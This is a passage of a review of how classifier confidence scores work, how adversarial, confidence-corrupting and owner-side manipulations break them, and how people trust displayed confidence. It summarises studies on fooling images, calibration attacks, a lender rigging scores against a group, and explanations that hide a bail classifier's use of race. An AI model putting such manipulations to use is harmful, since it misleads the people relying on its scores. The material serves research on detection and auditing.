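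The results in the moderate setting are less reassuring, because most attacks succeeded and detection was poor. Among the attacked images, the consistency score still separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of at least 79% in every setting, while the MSP's AUROC never exceeded 50%. Kalita and Singh tried only one way of combining the attacker's two aims, and they do not claim that the check would withstand a stronger attack.

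### Stopping at the boundary or going past it

Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the input close to the boundary. *ADDMU* (2022) found that detectors for attacks on text classifiers mostly caught texts close to the boundary, where the top two classes have similar probabilities. Two of the detectors did worse than guessing when the attacks continued further past the boundary, because they had been detecting closeness to it. This hardly reduced the quality of the altered texts.

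Distance to the boundary in input space is no better as a general test for tampering. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) found that attacked images were on average 0.37 from the nearest boundary, while natural images were 0.27 from it. A system that rejected images close to the boundary would have rejected natural images slightly more often than attacked ones.

A large distance to the decision boundary can be a sign of an attack. Natural images tend to have a boundary close by in some direction, even when random noise does not change their labels. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), attacked images ended up very close to the boundary unless the attacker also made them resistant to random noise. Those that resisted noise lay unusually far from the boundary, so a second test could detect them. The method therefore checks that an image both resists random noise and has a boundary nearby,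 rather than treating a greater distance as safer.

### Images that people cannot recognise

An attacker can create a misleading image without starting from a real photograph. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used a search that repeatedly altered artificial images and kept those that raised a network's confidence in a chosen class. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, but the search produced meaningless patterns that a digit classifier labelled as digits with a median confidence of 99.99%.

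AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, classified regular patterns with a median confidence of 88% across the 1,000 classes. Its median confidence for images resembling television static was only 22%, though 45 classes had examples above 99%. Some of the patterns contained a feature of their class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such images lie deep inside a class's region but far from any natural image, like the point (20, 50) in the earlier example of cats and dogs.

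In *SPOOF* (2025), Gupta, Adami and Dolson repeated these tests on AlexNet and two later designs. They also tried a simpler search that starts from a black image. The table gives the median confidence in the chosen class.

| Network | Regular patterns | Static | Nearly black images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8% | 25.9% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 28.7% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5% | 95.1% | 99.6% |

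The newer networks were harder to fool with regular patterns, but ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, was much easier to fool with static. The nearly black images differed from a blank image in less than 4% of their pixels. Such images are unlikely to occur by chance, since the search used 50,000 queries for each.

Vision models have improved far more at recognising real but distorted photographs. *LAION-C* (2025) found that the best models now match or outperform people at this, whereas people were far ahead a few years earlier. Better recognition evidently does not ensure low confidence on images that contain nothing to recognise.

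Adding a class for fooling images has had mixed results. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a new ImageNet network with this extra class, the median confidence for regular patterns fell from 88% to 12%. For digits, 15 rounds of such training did not help. Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer, and AlexNet's median confidence for regular patterns fell only from 91% to 84%. With three times as many queries, nearly black images still reached at least 97% confidence on all three retrained networks. Because this defence changed only one layer, the result does not rule out a better one.

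### Corrupting confidence without changing labels

Operators who monitor accuracy may notice an attack that causes many errors, but an attack that changes only the confidence leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose an attacker lowers the MSP of the seven correct predictions among the earlier ten to 0.60 and raises the MSP of the three wrong ones to 0.95. Accuracy is still 70%, but a threshold of 0.70 now accepts only the three errors.

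In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) altered ImageNet images, moving those a classifier labelled correctly towards the decision boundary and those it labelled incorrectly away from it. One network, EfficientNet-B0, kept its accuracy of 77.7%, but almost all of the 20% of predictions with the highest MSPs were now wrong. The error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage, rose from 6.9% to 55.3%, close to the 56% or so that the worst possible ordering would give. No colour value changed by more than 0.5% of its range.

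That attack used the network's internal details. When Galil and El-Yaniv instead designed the changes using ten other networks, the average error rate rose to 18.5%. Combining several networks reduced the damage but did not prevent it. A network with a built-in option to reject inputs was also vulnerable, and its error rate among accepted predictions rose from 0.12% to 8.0%.

The attacker needs to know which predictions are right, or have a good substitute such as another accurate model. But some attackers would not care which predictions are right. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of someone who wants a loan company to fail and raises its model's confidence in every approval.

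Attacks on confidence also severely worsen calibration. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) raised the expected calibration error (ECE) of a CIFAR-100 network with 88% accuracy from 5.2% to 60.6% without changing any predicted labels. Three detectors had AUROCs of 90% to 100% on ordinary attacks of the same type, but 54% to 89% on the attack on confidence.

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. Starting from an MSP of about 90%, Obadinma and colleagues needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower it by about ten points and 36.5 to raise it to 99%. The softmax formula partly explains the difference. With two classes, the logit margin must fall by 0.8 to lower the MSP from 90% to 80%, but must rise by 2.4 to reach 99%.

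Bayesian neural networks, which average over many plausible sets of weights, have the same weakness. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025), small changes to the images almost erased the difference in entropy between familiar and out-of-distribution images, and accuracy on the accepted predictions dropped sharply. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues studied models that answer questions about images and reversed the confidence ranking of right and wrong answers without changing any answer.

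Grabinski, Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, found that adversarial training made networks significantly less overconfident, even on clean images. But Galil and El-Yaniv's test of one adversarially trained network suggested that standard adversarial training gives little protection against attacks aimed at confidence.

### Model owners who lower confidence

The owner of a model can manipulate its scores without changing the inputs. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that wants to turn away a particular group. The lender trains its model to give members of that group low confidence scores, then sends them through a discouraging review, so regulators see fewer outright refusals.

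To show that this is possible, Rabanser and colleagues retrained networks to have low confidence for a chosen group while still predicting the right label. In the loan example, they aimed for an MSP of about 0.6 for the group, so that a threshold of 0.8 would reject nearly all its members. The last column gives the difference between confidence and accuracy among predictions at the targeted confidence level.

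| Task | Targeted group | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Gap at targeted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, low credit score, home improvement loan | 91.7%, 91.8% | 0.9%, 2.9% | 11.4% |
| Income above $50,000 | Married people in professional jobs | 85.0%, 84.9% | 1.1%, 2.3% | 9.2% |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 56.9%, 57.0% | 6.7%, 17.3% | 32.9% |

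Checking accuracy would not reveal the manipulation, even within the targeted group, because the loan model classified 94% of those applicants correctly both before and after. Its overall ECE of 2.9% might not raise suspicion either, since Guo and colleagues found higher values for many ordinary networks. The group made up only 2.2% of the data, so it had little effect on the average.

Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose an audit that checks calibration separately at each confidence level. If predictions with an MSP of 0.6 are correct far more than 60% of the time, the low confidence may be artificial. The audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove that the scores come from its actual model without revealing the weights. The proof took 0.42 seconds per loan application, but more than five minutes per photograph for the larger age-prediction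 network.

A failed audit justifies investigation but doesn't prove manipulation, because models that haven't been manipulated can also be badly calibrated. Passing is informative only if the test data include enough people from the targeted group. When Rabanser and colleagues removed these people from the data, the manipulation became much harder to detect. An auditor who doesn't know which group may have been targeted could easily include too few of its members.

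## How people's trust responds to a displayed confidence

People tend to follow a model more often when it displays high confidence, but their decisions don't always improve, and their stated trust may not change. The evidence comes from eight studies that displayed probabilities or other confidence scores. None displayed distance to the decision boundary, so they don't show how people would respond to it.

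### Following the score without deciding better

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) paid 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000. In each of 40 cases, participants saw eight attributes, such as age and occupation, made a prediction, and then chose whether to keep it or adopt the model's. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. This number was a real model's rounded probability for its predicted class, and it matched actual frequencies well. The researchers don't report the type of model, so the number may not have been a softmax value.

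Trust was measured by how often participants switched to the model's prediction when they disagreed with it. When the model's confidence was not displayed, they switched about equally often whether it was high or low, but when it was displayed, they switched much more often if it was above 80%. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to decide whether to use the model's prediction without seeing it.

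But displaying confidence didn't significantly improve the accuracy of the final predictions. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. Zhang and colleagues point out that the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people.

| | Model right | Person right | They disagree | Model right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 high-confidence cases | 92 | 84 | 12 | 10 |
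| 100 low-confidence cases | 56 | 52 | 40 | 22 |

A person who sees no confidence score and switches to the model's answer in a random half of the disagreements gets 142 cases right on average. A person who uses the score as intended, taking the model's answer when its confidence is high and keeping their own when it is low, gets 92 + 52 = 144 right. An experiment with 72 participants could easily miss this improvement of one percentage point. A person who copied the model every time would get 148 right.

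The score helps little with high-confidence cases because the person and the model rarely disagree. In low-confidence cases, it correctly indicates that the model may be wrong, but the person's answer is no better. If a person is less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, no rule based on the model's score alone can beat copying the model. To do better, the person also needs some idea of when their own answer is good.

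To give some participants such an advantage, Zhang and colleagues trained a second model without marital status, the most informative attribute, and told these participants that they had information the model lacked. This made no significant difference to switching, perhaps because the second model was only one percentage point less accurate than the first.

### When people are unsure and the model is confident

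*Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) used a similar task with 112 participants and found more benefit. Each participant predicted 16 salaries, chosen to include four for each combination of high or low personal confidence and high or low model confidence. The displayed number was a real probability, but it came from a set of decision trees rather than a neural network.

Participants who saw the model's confidence along with its prediction significantly exceeded its 75% accuracy, while those who saw only the prediction did not. The first group's improvement over their unassisted answers came mainly from cases where they were unsure and the model's confidence was high. The model's prediction made almost no difference when they were confident and its confidence was low.

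Participants in this study were about as accurate as the model before they saw its advice, whereas Zhang and colleagues' participants were less accurate. The balanced selection also created many cases where only the participant or only the model was confident. Such cases may be less common in practice, because the same cases are often hard for both people and models.

Papantonis and Belle noticed that the improvement from displayed confidence was significant overall but not for high-confidence or low-confidence predictions separately. They call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups. A simpler explanation may be that splitting the data leaves fewer cases in each part, which can make a real effect statistically insignificant. Their more detailed comparison still found that the benefit depended on people's own confidence, which is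 a reason to record it.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

Researchers disagree about whether switching to the model's answer measures trust. Zhang and colleagues chose this measure because earlier work suggested that people's stated trust poorly predicts what they do. Papantonis and Belle object that switching measures reliance, which can occur without trust. Counting how often a person's final answer agrees with the model's is even less informative, because the person may have reached that answer independently.

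After each prediction, participants rated how much they had relied on the model, understood it and trusted it, on scales from 1 to 7. Reported reliance was 7.8% lower when participants were confident in their own answer, a difference about three times as large as the 2.4% increase when the model was confident. Among participants who saw the model's confidence and no further information, however, reported reliance was 9.8% higher for confident predictions.

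In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) measured both actions and stated trust. In one experiment, 150 participants saw a network's probability of rain for each of 20 days and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 participants rated how likely they were to approve each of 20 loans, then saw the probability of repayment and could revise their rating. After learning what happened, participants rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

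The probabilities came from real networks that used a sigmoid function, which is equivalent to softmax with two classes. Some participants saw the raw outputs, and others saw calibrated ones. Calibration reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 8.9% to 0.8% for rain and from 6.4% to 0.6% for loans.

Nizri and colleagues also tested a correction based on prospect theory, an account of how people make risky decisions. According to this theory, people treat low probabilities as higher than they are and high probabilities as lower:

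perceived probability = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), where p is the displayed probability and γ is 0.71

A displayed probability of 90% is then perceived as about 79%, and 10% as about 17%. The correction reverses this distortion. To make an 80% chance of rain seem like 80%, the system must display about 91%. (The approximate formula used in the experiments gives 94%.)

Calibration alone hardly changed the correlation between the model's predictions and people's actions. Adding the correction to the calibrated probabilities produced the highest correlation in both experiments. In the rain experiment, this correlation was significantly higher than with any other version, but in the loan experiment it was not significantly higher than with the correction applied to the raw outputs. Stated trust did not differ significantly between any of these versions. It was lowest in a control version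 with random outcomes, so participants' ratings did respond when the predictions were unrelated to the outcomes.

Correlation is a limited test of calibration. If calibration moved every probability proportionally towards 50%, people could adjust their actions accordingly and the correlation would stay the same. The correction also spreads out the displayed numbers, which may make them easier to distinguish and so raise the correlation for reasons unrelated to prospect theory. Closer agreement with a model's predictions also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

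The corrected numbers were also deliberately miscalibrated, since a displayed 94% stood for an 80% chance. People may respond better to a miscalibrated number than to an accurate one. Nizri and colleagues cite a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which overstating a model's confidence improved people's final accuracy.

Ingram, Moreton and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the example of the cat photograph. In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, they asked 74 participants to accept or reject AlexNet's labels for 160 images, half of them cropped and blurred. Some versions of the interface displayed confidence as a bar graph, a percentage or a coloured icon. The displayed confidence probably came from softmax values, which AlexNet normally produces.

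Participants typically preferred the versions that displayed confidence, but the display did not appear to improve their trust. Trust depended mainly on whether the labels were correct. However, average trust is a crude measure of a score's usefulness, because a good score should increase trust in some labels and reduce it in others, which could leave the average unchanged.

### Learning what a score means

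People who use a system repeatedly may learn to correct for its overconfidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 participants and confidence scores generated for the experiment. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the answer was right and immediately learned the result.

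The dots didn't help participants, because there were equal numbers of each colour. The AI was supposedly right half the time, so participants could do better than chance only by learning what its confidence meant. Each participant saw one of four kinds of score.

| Score | Best rule for accepting the answer | Accuracy in trials 1–10 | Accuracy in trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
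| Overconfident | Confidence above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants handled overconfident and underconfident scores as well as standard ones. They had much more trouble with reversed scores, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In the last 20 trials, 44% of participants with reversed scores were right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

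Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a formula for the chance that a person gives the AI of being right:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of displayed confidence

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), b is baseline trust, and w is sensitivity to the score. Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and an average w of 0.69, so they would expect an answer displayed with 50% confidence to be right about 65% of the time, and one displayed with 90% confidence to be right about 89% of the time.

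After each trial, b and w change in proportion to the prediction error, which is the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) minus the perceived accuracy. Suppose the overconfident AI displays 90% and is wrong. The error is −0.89. With that group's average learning rates for wrong answers, b falls by 0.41 and w by 0.10. The next time the AI displays 90%, the person expects it to be right about 82% of the time.

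Over 50 trials, average baseline trust in the overconfident AI fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose. Participants learned to discount the AI's confidence without ignoring it. When the scores were reversed, successful learners ended with a strongly negative w, so they treated high confidence as a warning. The others ended with a w close to zero because they had stopped believing the score but had not learned to use it in reverse.

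This signal was unusually easy to learn from. The formula that generated the standard scores implies that, before rounding, they had an AUROC of about 99.8% for separating right from wrong answers, compared with about 92% for the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of Gogulapati's image classifier. Participants also got immediate feedback after every trial. A doctor may learn the correct diagnosis months later or never, and so has much less opportunity to correct for a misleading score.

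### Confidence from several models

People may also reasonably ignore confidence when its meaning varies between models. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players competed in teams with help from 16 AI agents built on language models. The teams first agreed on an answer to each question, then saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation. They could keep their answer, adopt one of the agents' answers or choose another. The agents reported their own confidence, so these scores were not softmax values.

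With the agents' help, the teams' accuracy rose from 42.8% on their first answers to 81.7% on their final answers, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen agent. But confidence did not strongly predict whether a team changed its answer. Teams switched 82% of the time when both agents gave the same correct answer and 45% of the time when the agents disagreed, even if one of them was right.

Gor and colleagues also used recordings of the games to classify the reasons for changes. Teams cited confidence for only about 2% of their choices (roughly 11 of 682, by one count), and about six of those were correct. That is too few to measure how well people use confidence. The scores were also a poor guide, since choosing by the agents' confidence did little better than chance when the people and agents disagreed.

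In one example, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. The team had already chosen nitrogen and kept it. Even if each agent's more confident answers are more likely to be correct, an answer one agent gives with 93% confidence need not be more likely to be correct than one another agent gives with 87%. So a team that mostly ignored such comparisons was not necessarily making a mistake.

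An agent's agreement could also mislead a team by making a wrong answer seem better supported than it was. When a team's first answer was wrong and only one of the two agents agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%).

### Why calibrated confidence can still mislead

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, argue that even perfectly calibrated confidence can prevent a rational person from making the best decisions. Their argument applies to decisions with two options, such as whether to treat a patient:

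1. The doctor has some confidence that the patient has the disease, then sees the classifier's confidence. The best decision depends on the probability of disease given both.
2. The doctor benefits more from treating a sick patient than a healthy one, and from leaving a healthy patient untreated than a sick one. The best rule is therefore to treat when the probability is above some threshold.
3. A rational doctor who would treat at one pair of confidence levels would also treat if either level were higher and nothing else changed.
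4. Calibration fixes the average frequency of disease at each level of the classifier's confidence. It does not fix the frequency at each combination of the classifier's confidence and the doctor's.
5. The disease may therefore be less common when both are suspicious than when only the classifier is. The best rule then requires the doctor to treat the less suspicious-looking patients and leave the others untreated, which a rational doctor would not do.

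In an invented example of 500 chest X-rays, old scars raise both the doctor's suspicion of disease and the classifier's predicted probability of it, although many patients with scars are healthy. The classifier also detects faint signs of disease that the doctor cannot see.

| Doctor's suspicion | Classifier's confidence | Patients | Patients with the disease | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
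| Low | 10% | 300 | 30 (10%) | Don't treat |
| Low | 60% | 100 | 80 (80%) | Treat |
| High | 60% | 100 | 40 (40%) | Don't treat |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated, since 30 of the 300 patients scored at 10% have the disease, as do 120 of the 200 scored at 60%. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, because 40% of patients have the disease when suspicion is high and 27.5% when it is low.

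If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best decisions are right for 270 + 80 + 60 = 410 patients. But a doctor who treats patients with low suspicion and a score of 60% will also treat those with high suspicion and the same score. This gives 390 right decisions, the most possible under any rule consistent with the third premise.

The remedy is to make the classifier's confidence "human-aligned", which means that the true probability never falls when both the person's confidence and the classifier's stay the same or rise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that a rational person can then make the best possible decisions. One way to do this is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the classifier separately for each level of the doctor's suspicion. The score of 60% becomes 80% for patients with low suspicion and 40% for those with high suspicion. A doctor who treats everyone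 with a score above 50% then makes all 410 right decisions.

This works only if the doctor states a level of suspicion before seeing the score and the developer has enough labelled cases at each level. The theorem shows that calibrated scores can be misaligned, not that they usually are.

The third premise is the most debatable. A doctor who knew about the scars could reasonably treat shared suspicion as a reason for caution. "Rational" here describes someone who treats more confidence as more evidence, whatever its source. Experience might teach people to make exceptions, but many participants in Li and Steyvers' experiment failed to learn reversed scores, which suggests that this can be difficult.

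Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in existing data from 471 participants, who gave their confidence before and after seeing advice presented as a classifier's confidence. The paper doesn't identify these values as softmax outputs. The tasks were to date paintings, detect sarcasm, recognise US cities and predict incomes. Participants moved further towards an answer when the displayed confidence in it was higher, which fits the third premise.

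Alignment was best in the cities task, the only one where people with advice outperformed the classifier alone. It was worst in the income task, where the probability of a high income fell by 30 percentage points between two combinations of confidence when it should have stayed the same or risen. The four tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show that alignment caused the difference.

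### Testing alignment with a card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) ran a more direct test in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, recruiting 703 people for a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 of the 65 red and black cards in a pile. They stated their confidence that a randomly picked card was red and guessed its colour. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change both answers. Each correct final guess earned a point worth £0.12, and each wrong one lost a point.

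The experimenters set the AI's confidence to be calibrated, rather than taking it from a softmax output. For example, a displayed confidence of about 60% might accompany one pile that was 50% red and another that was 70% red. The experimenters controlled alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. In one group, they showed too many red cards from the less red pile and too few from the redder one. These participants therefore tended to be more confident in red when it was less likely, even though the AI's confidence was the same.

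About 100 people played in each of four groups, and the other 302 provided data for realigning the AI's confidence. The alignment error below is the largest drop in the probability of red between two combinations of confidence where that probability should not have dropped.

| Cards that participants saw | Largest alignment error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 6 points | 5.5% |
| Biased away from the AI's confidence | 10 points | 9.0% |
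| Biased towards the AI's confidence | 20 points | 3.6% |
| Biased towards it, with the AI's confidence realigned | 12 points | 3.3% |

The group with the worst alignment had better calibration than the two groups with the best alignment, so calibration is no substitute for alignment.

The best guess was the more common colour in the pile. When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. In some other rounds, however, participants in the better-aligned groups abandoned a good first guess because of the AI.

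This large difference may not be due to alignment alone. The groups saw different samples of cards, so they made mistakes on different kinds of pile. When the cards were biased towards the AI's confidence, participants and the AI also disagreed less often. This gave the AI fewer chances to correct a mistake, because combining two opinions by any rule helps little when both parties have been misled in the same direction.

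The realigned group allows a cleaner comparison with the worst-aligned group because their cards had the same bias. Realignment increased the share of best final guesses by only about two percentage points, whether or not the first guess was already the best one. The evidence for this increase was strong when it was and weak when it was not. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that more data or finer adjustments could produce a larger gain.

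The best accuracy that a rational player could have achieved from the two confidence levels hardly differed between the groups, while the accuracy of people's actual final guesses differed more. The theorem concerns this upper limit, so it cannot by itself explain most of the difference in how people played. Better alignment may have made the AI's confidence easier to use, but the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of giving people different cards.

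## Reasons for trust that the scores do not contain

A prediction can be correct, have a high maximum softmax probability (MSP) and lie far from the decision boundary, and a sensible person may still refuse to rely on it because of how the classifier reached it. If so, trust should not depend on the scores alone, however well they predict errors.

### The wolf in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of what the animal looked like.

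"Why Should I Trust You?" gives no confidence values for its wolf and husky predictions, but a simplified classifier can show what they might be. Suppose its wolf logit minus its husky logit equals 8s − 4, where s is the fraction of the background covered in snow.

| Photograph | Label | Outcome | Logit margin | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | Wolf | Right | 4 | 0.982 |
| Husky in snow | Wolf | Wrong | 4 | 0.982 |
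| Husky on grass | Husky | Right | 4 | 0.982 |
| Wolf on grass | Husky | Wrong | 4 | 0.982 |

The photograph of the wolf in snow is also far from the boundary, since its label changes only if someone removes half the snow. A better classifier that relied on the animal's muzzle could give the photograph the same logits. Distance to the boundary does not show whether flipping the label requires changing the animal or the snow.

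Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the real classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the other two mislabelled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. They answered both questions again after seeing which parts of each photograph had contributed to its label.

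| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

Classifiers also pick up such shortcuts by accident. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) gives the example of recognising waterbirds by the water behind them, and notes that it is hard to tell whether an accurate model is robust or "right for the wrong reasons". *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that reliance on shortcuts in medical image classifiers appeared as overconfidence in the intermediate layers, which a user who sees only the final MSP would miss.

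### Removing what should not count

The students' explanations came from LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues designed to work with any classifier:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies with random parts removed, and record the probability that the classifier gives the label for each copy.
3. Fit a simple weighted sum that predicts these probabilities from the parts present, counting copies close to the original more heavily.
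4. Show the parts with the largest weights.

LIME finds reasons for a prediction by removing parts of the input and measuring how the softmax value changes. People read this same value as confidence, but a single value contains no reason for the prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed a test for individual predictions. A person decides which features should not count, and a prediction is untrustworthy if removing them changes it. Suppose a linear classifier of newsgroup messages adds 2 to its score for each of the words "Posting", "Host" and "atheist", and subtracts 1 for "church". A positive score means "Atheism". "Posting" and "Host" come from message headers, so they should not count.

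| Words in the message | Score | MSP | Score without header words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting, Host, church | 3 | 0.953 | −1 | Untrustworthy |
| Posting, atheist, church | 3 | 0.953 | 1 | Trustworthy |

Both messages have the same MSP and the same distance to the boundary. The test separates them without using the correct label, so a correct prediction can fail and an incorrect one can pass. The test is also coarse, because the second message passes even though a header word supplied most of its margin.

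To see whether explanations help people apply this test, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users reading book and DVD reviews. They marked a random 25% of the features as untrustworthy, and the simulated users discounted those features when they appeared in an explanation. The simulated users identified trustworthy predictions better with LIME than with three other explanation methods, for all four types of classifier tested. Real users would have a harder job because nobody tells them which features to distrust.

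A classifier can also make a wrong prediction for a sensible reason. One network labelled an acoustic guitar "electric guitar", with a probability of 0.32 against 0.24 for "acoustic guitar". LIME highlighted the fretboard, and Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this should increase trust in the classifier despite the error.

A classifier that relies on misleading features often makes errors later. The newsgroup classifier that relied on header words got 94.0% of held-out messages right, compared with 88.6% for a version trained without many of the misleading words. On web pages about the same two subjects, the original got 57.3% right and the other version got 69.0%. Someone choosing between them by held-out accuracy would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

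### When explanations mislead

Explanations can't safely replace scores, because they can hide a classifier's bad reasons as well as reveal them. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked law students which facts about a defendant should influence a bail decision. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier with 83% accuracy that used race and gender but neither of the two facts the students most often wanted to include.

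Each of 41 students saw either the classifier's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it. Fidelity is the share of cases where an explanation gives the same answer as the classifier.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the relevant facts | 98.9% | 10% |
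| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the relevant facts only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people, but the differences are very large. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared.

An explanation can match a classifier's answers almost perfectly without using the same features, because features can be correlated. If postcode largely predicts race, rules about postcodes will give nearly the same answers as rules about race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a misleading explanation can even match the classifier's answers perfectly. Letting people ask questions about the model may help. When six other students could ask how it treated different races and genders, only one trusted it.

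Even accurate information can raise trust in a bad model. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, used a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate. All 83 participants saw the candidates' details and the model's predictions. Those who also saw accuracy figures, charts and profiles of similar candidates agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. The additional information was accurate but did not reveal the model's rule, and no participant fully worked it out.

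Persuading people to trust a model can be useful when the model is accurate. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, a task at which people do little better than chance. Adding explanations to a classifier's labels improved people's accuracy about as much as telling them that the classifier was 87% accurate. Participants trusted its correct labels more often than its incorrect ones, which suggests that they were not simply deferring to it.

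*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that showing people a language model's reasoning or a later justification led them to accept more of its answers as correct. Accepted answers were least often wrong when people saw arguments both for and against them, so explanations that include the case against an answer seem safer than those that only defend it.

### Plausible errors and dangerous ones

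People also care what kind of mistake a classifier makes. Heuer and Breiter (2020), in *More Than Accuracy*, interviewed 15 students and engineers with a background in machine learning who had used three CIFAR-10 networks. Several judged plausible errors less harshly, and one said it was better to mistake a cat for a dog than for an aeroplane. All 15 found seeing the top three softmax values more helpful than seeing the labels alone.

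The MSP cannot encode this difference because it does not depend on what the classes mean. Swapping the names "dog" and "aeroplane" in a network's list of classes changes no logit, softmax value or distance to the boundary. A cat labelled "dog" at 0.84 therefore looks as safe as a cat labelled "aeroplane" at 0.84. Entropy and the logit margin have the same limitation.

Plausible errors are not always less harmful. A user will probably notice a cat labelled "aeroplane" but may believe a fox labelled "dog". The harm also depends on what happens next. Suppose an app labels two mushrooms as edible species, each with an MSP of 0.95. For one, the remaining 5% belongs to another edible species, and for the other it belongs to a deadly one. Only the first is fit to eat, although the MSPs are equal. If the softmax values are accurate, they can capture this risk once someone supplies the costs:

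expected harm = sum over all classes of (softmax value × harm if that class is the true one)

If eating the deadly species counts as a harm of 1,000 and eating either edible one as 0, the expected harm is 0 for the first mushroom and 50 for the second.

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, measured how much plausibility and danger affect people's judgements. In one experiment, 33 participants watched image sequences of people near railway tracks, in which a simulated AI highlighted everyone it had supposedly detected. They rated its performance from 0 to 100.

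| People the AI missed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| People who were hard to see | 66 |
| People in plain sight | 54 |

Danger affected the ratings more than plausibility did. When the missed people were hard to see, the rating was 82 if they were far away and clear of the train's path, but 36 if they were close and in its path. The participants knew that the AI's task was to detect people, not to judge danger. Their ratings were therefore a poor measure of how well the AI detected people, but someone deciding whether to let the train run has good reason to consider danger.

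The case for penalizing absurd errors more heavily is less clear. If a person overlooked someone in plain sight, we would naturally doubt their other observations. The same error is weaker evidence about a network's other predictions, because some images that are easy for people may be hard for a network. *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (Mueller, 2020) argues that people wrongly expect classifiers to work as human minds do.

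### Confidence and human judgement on the same images

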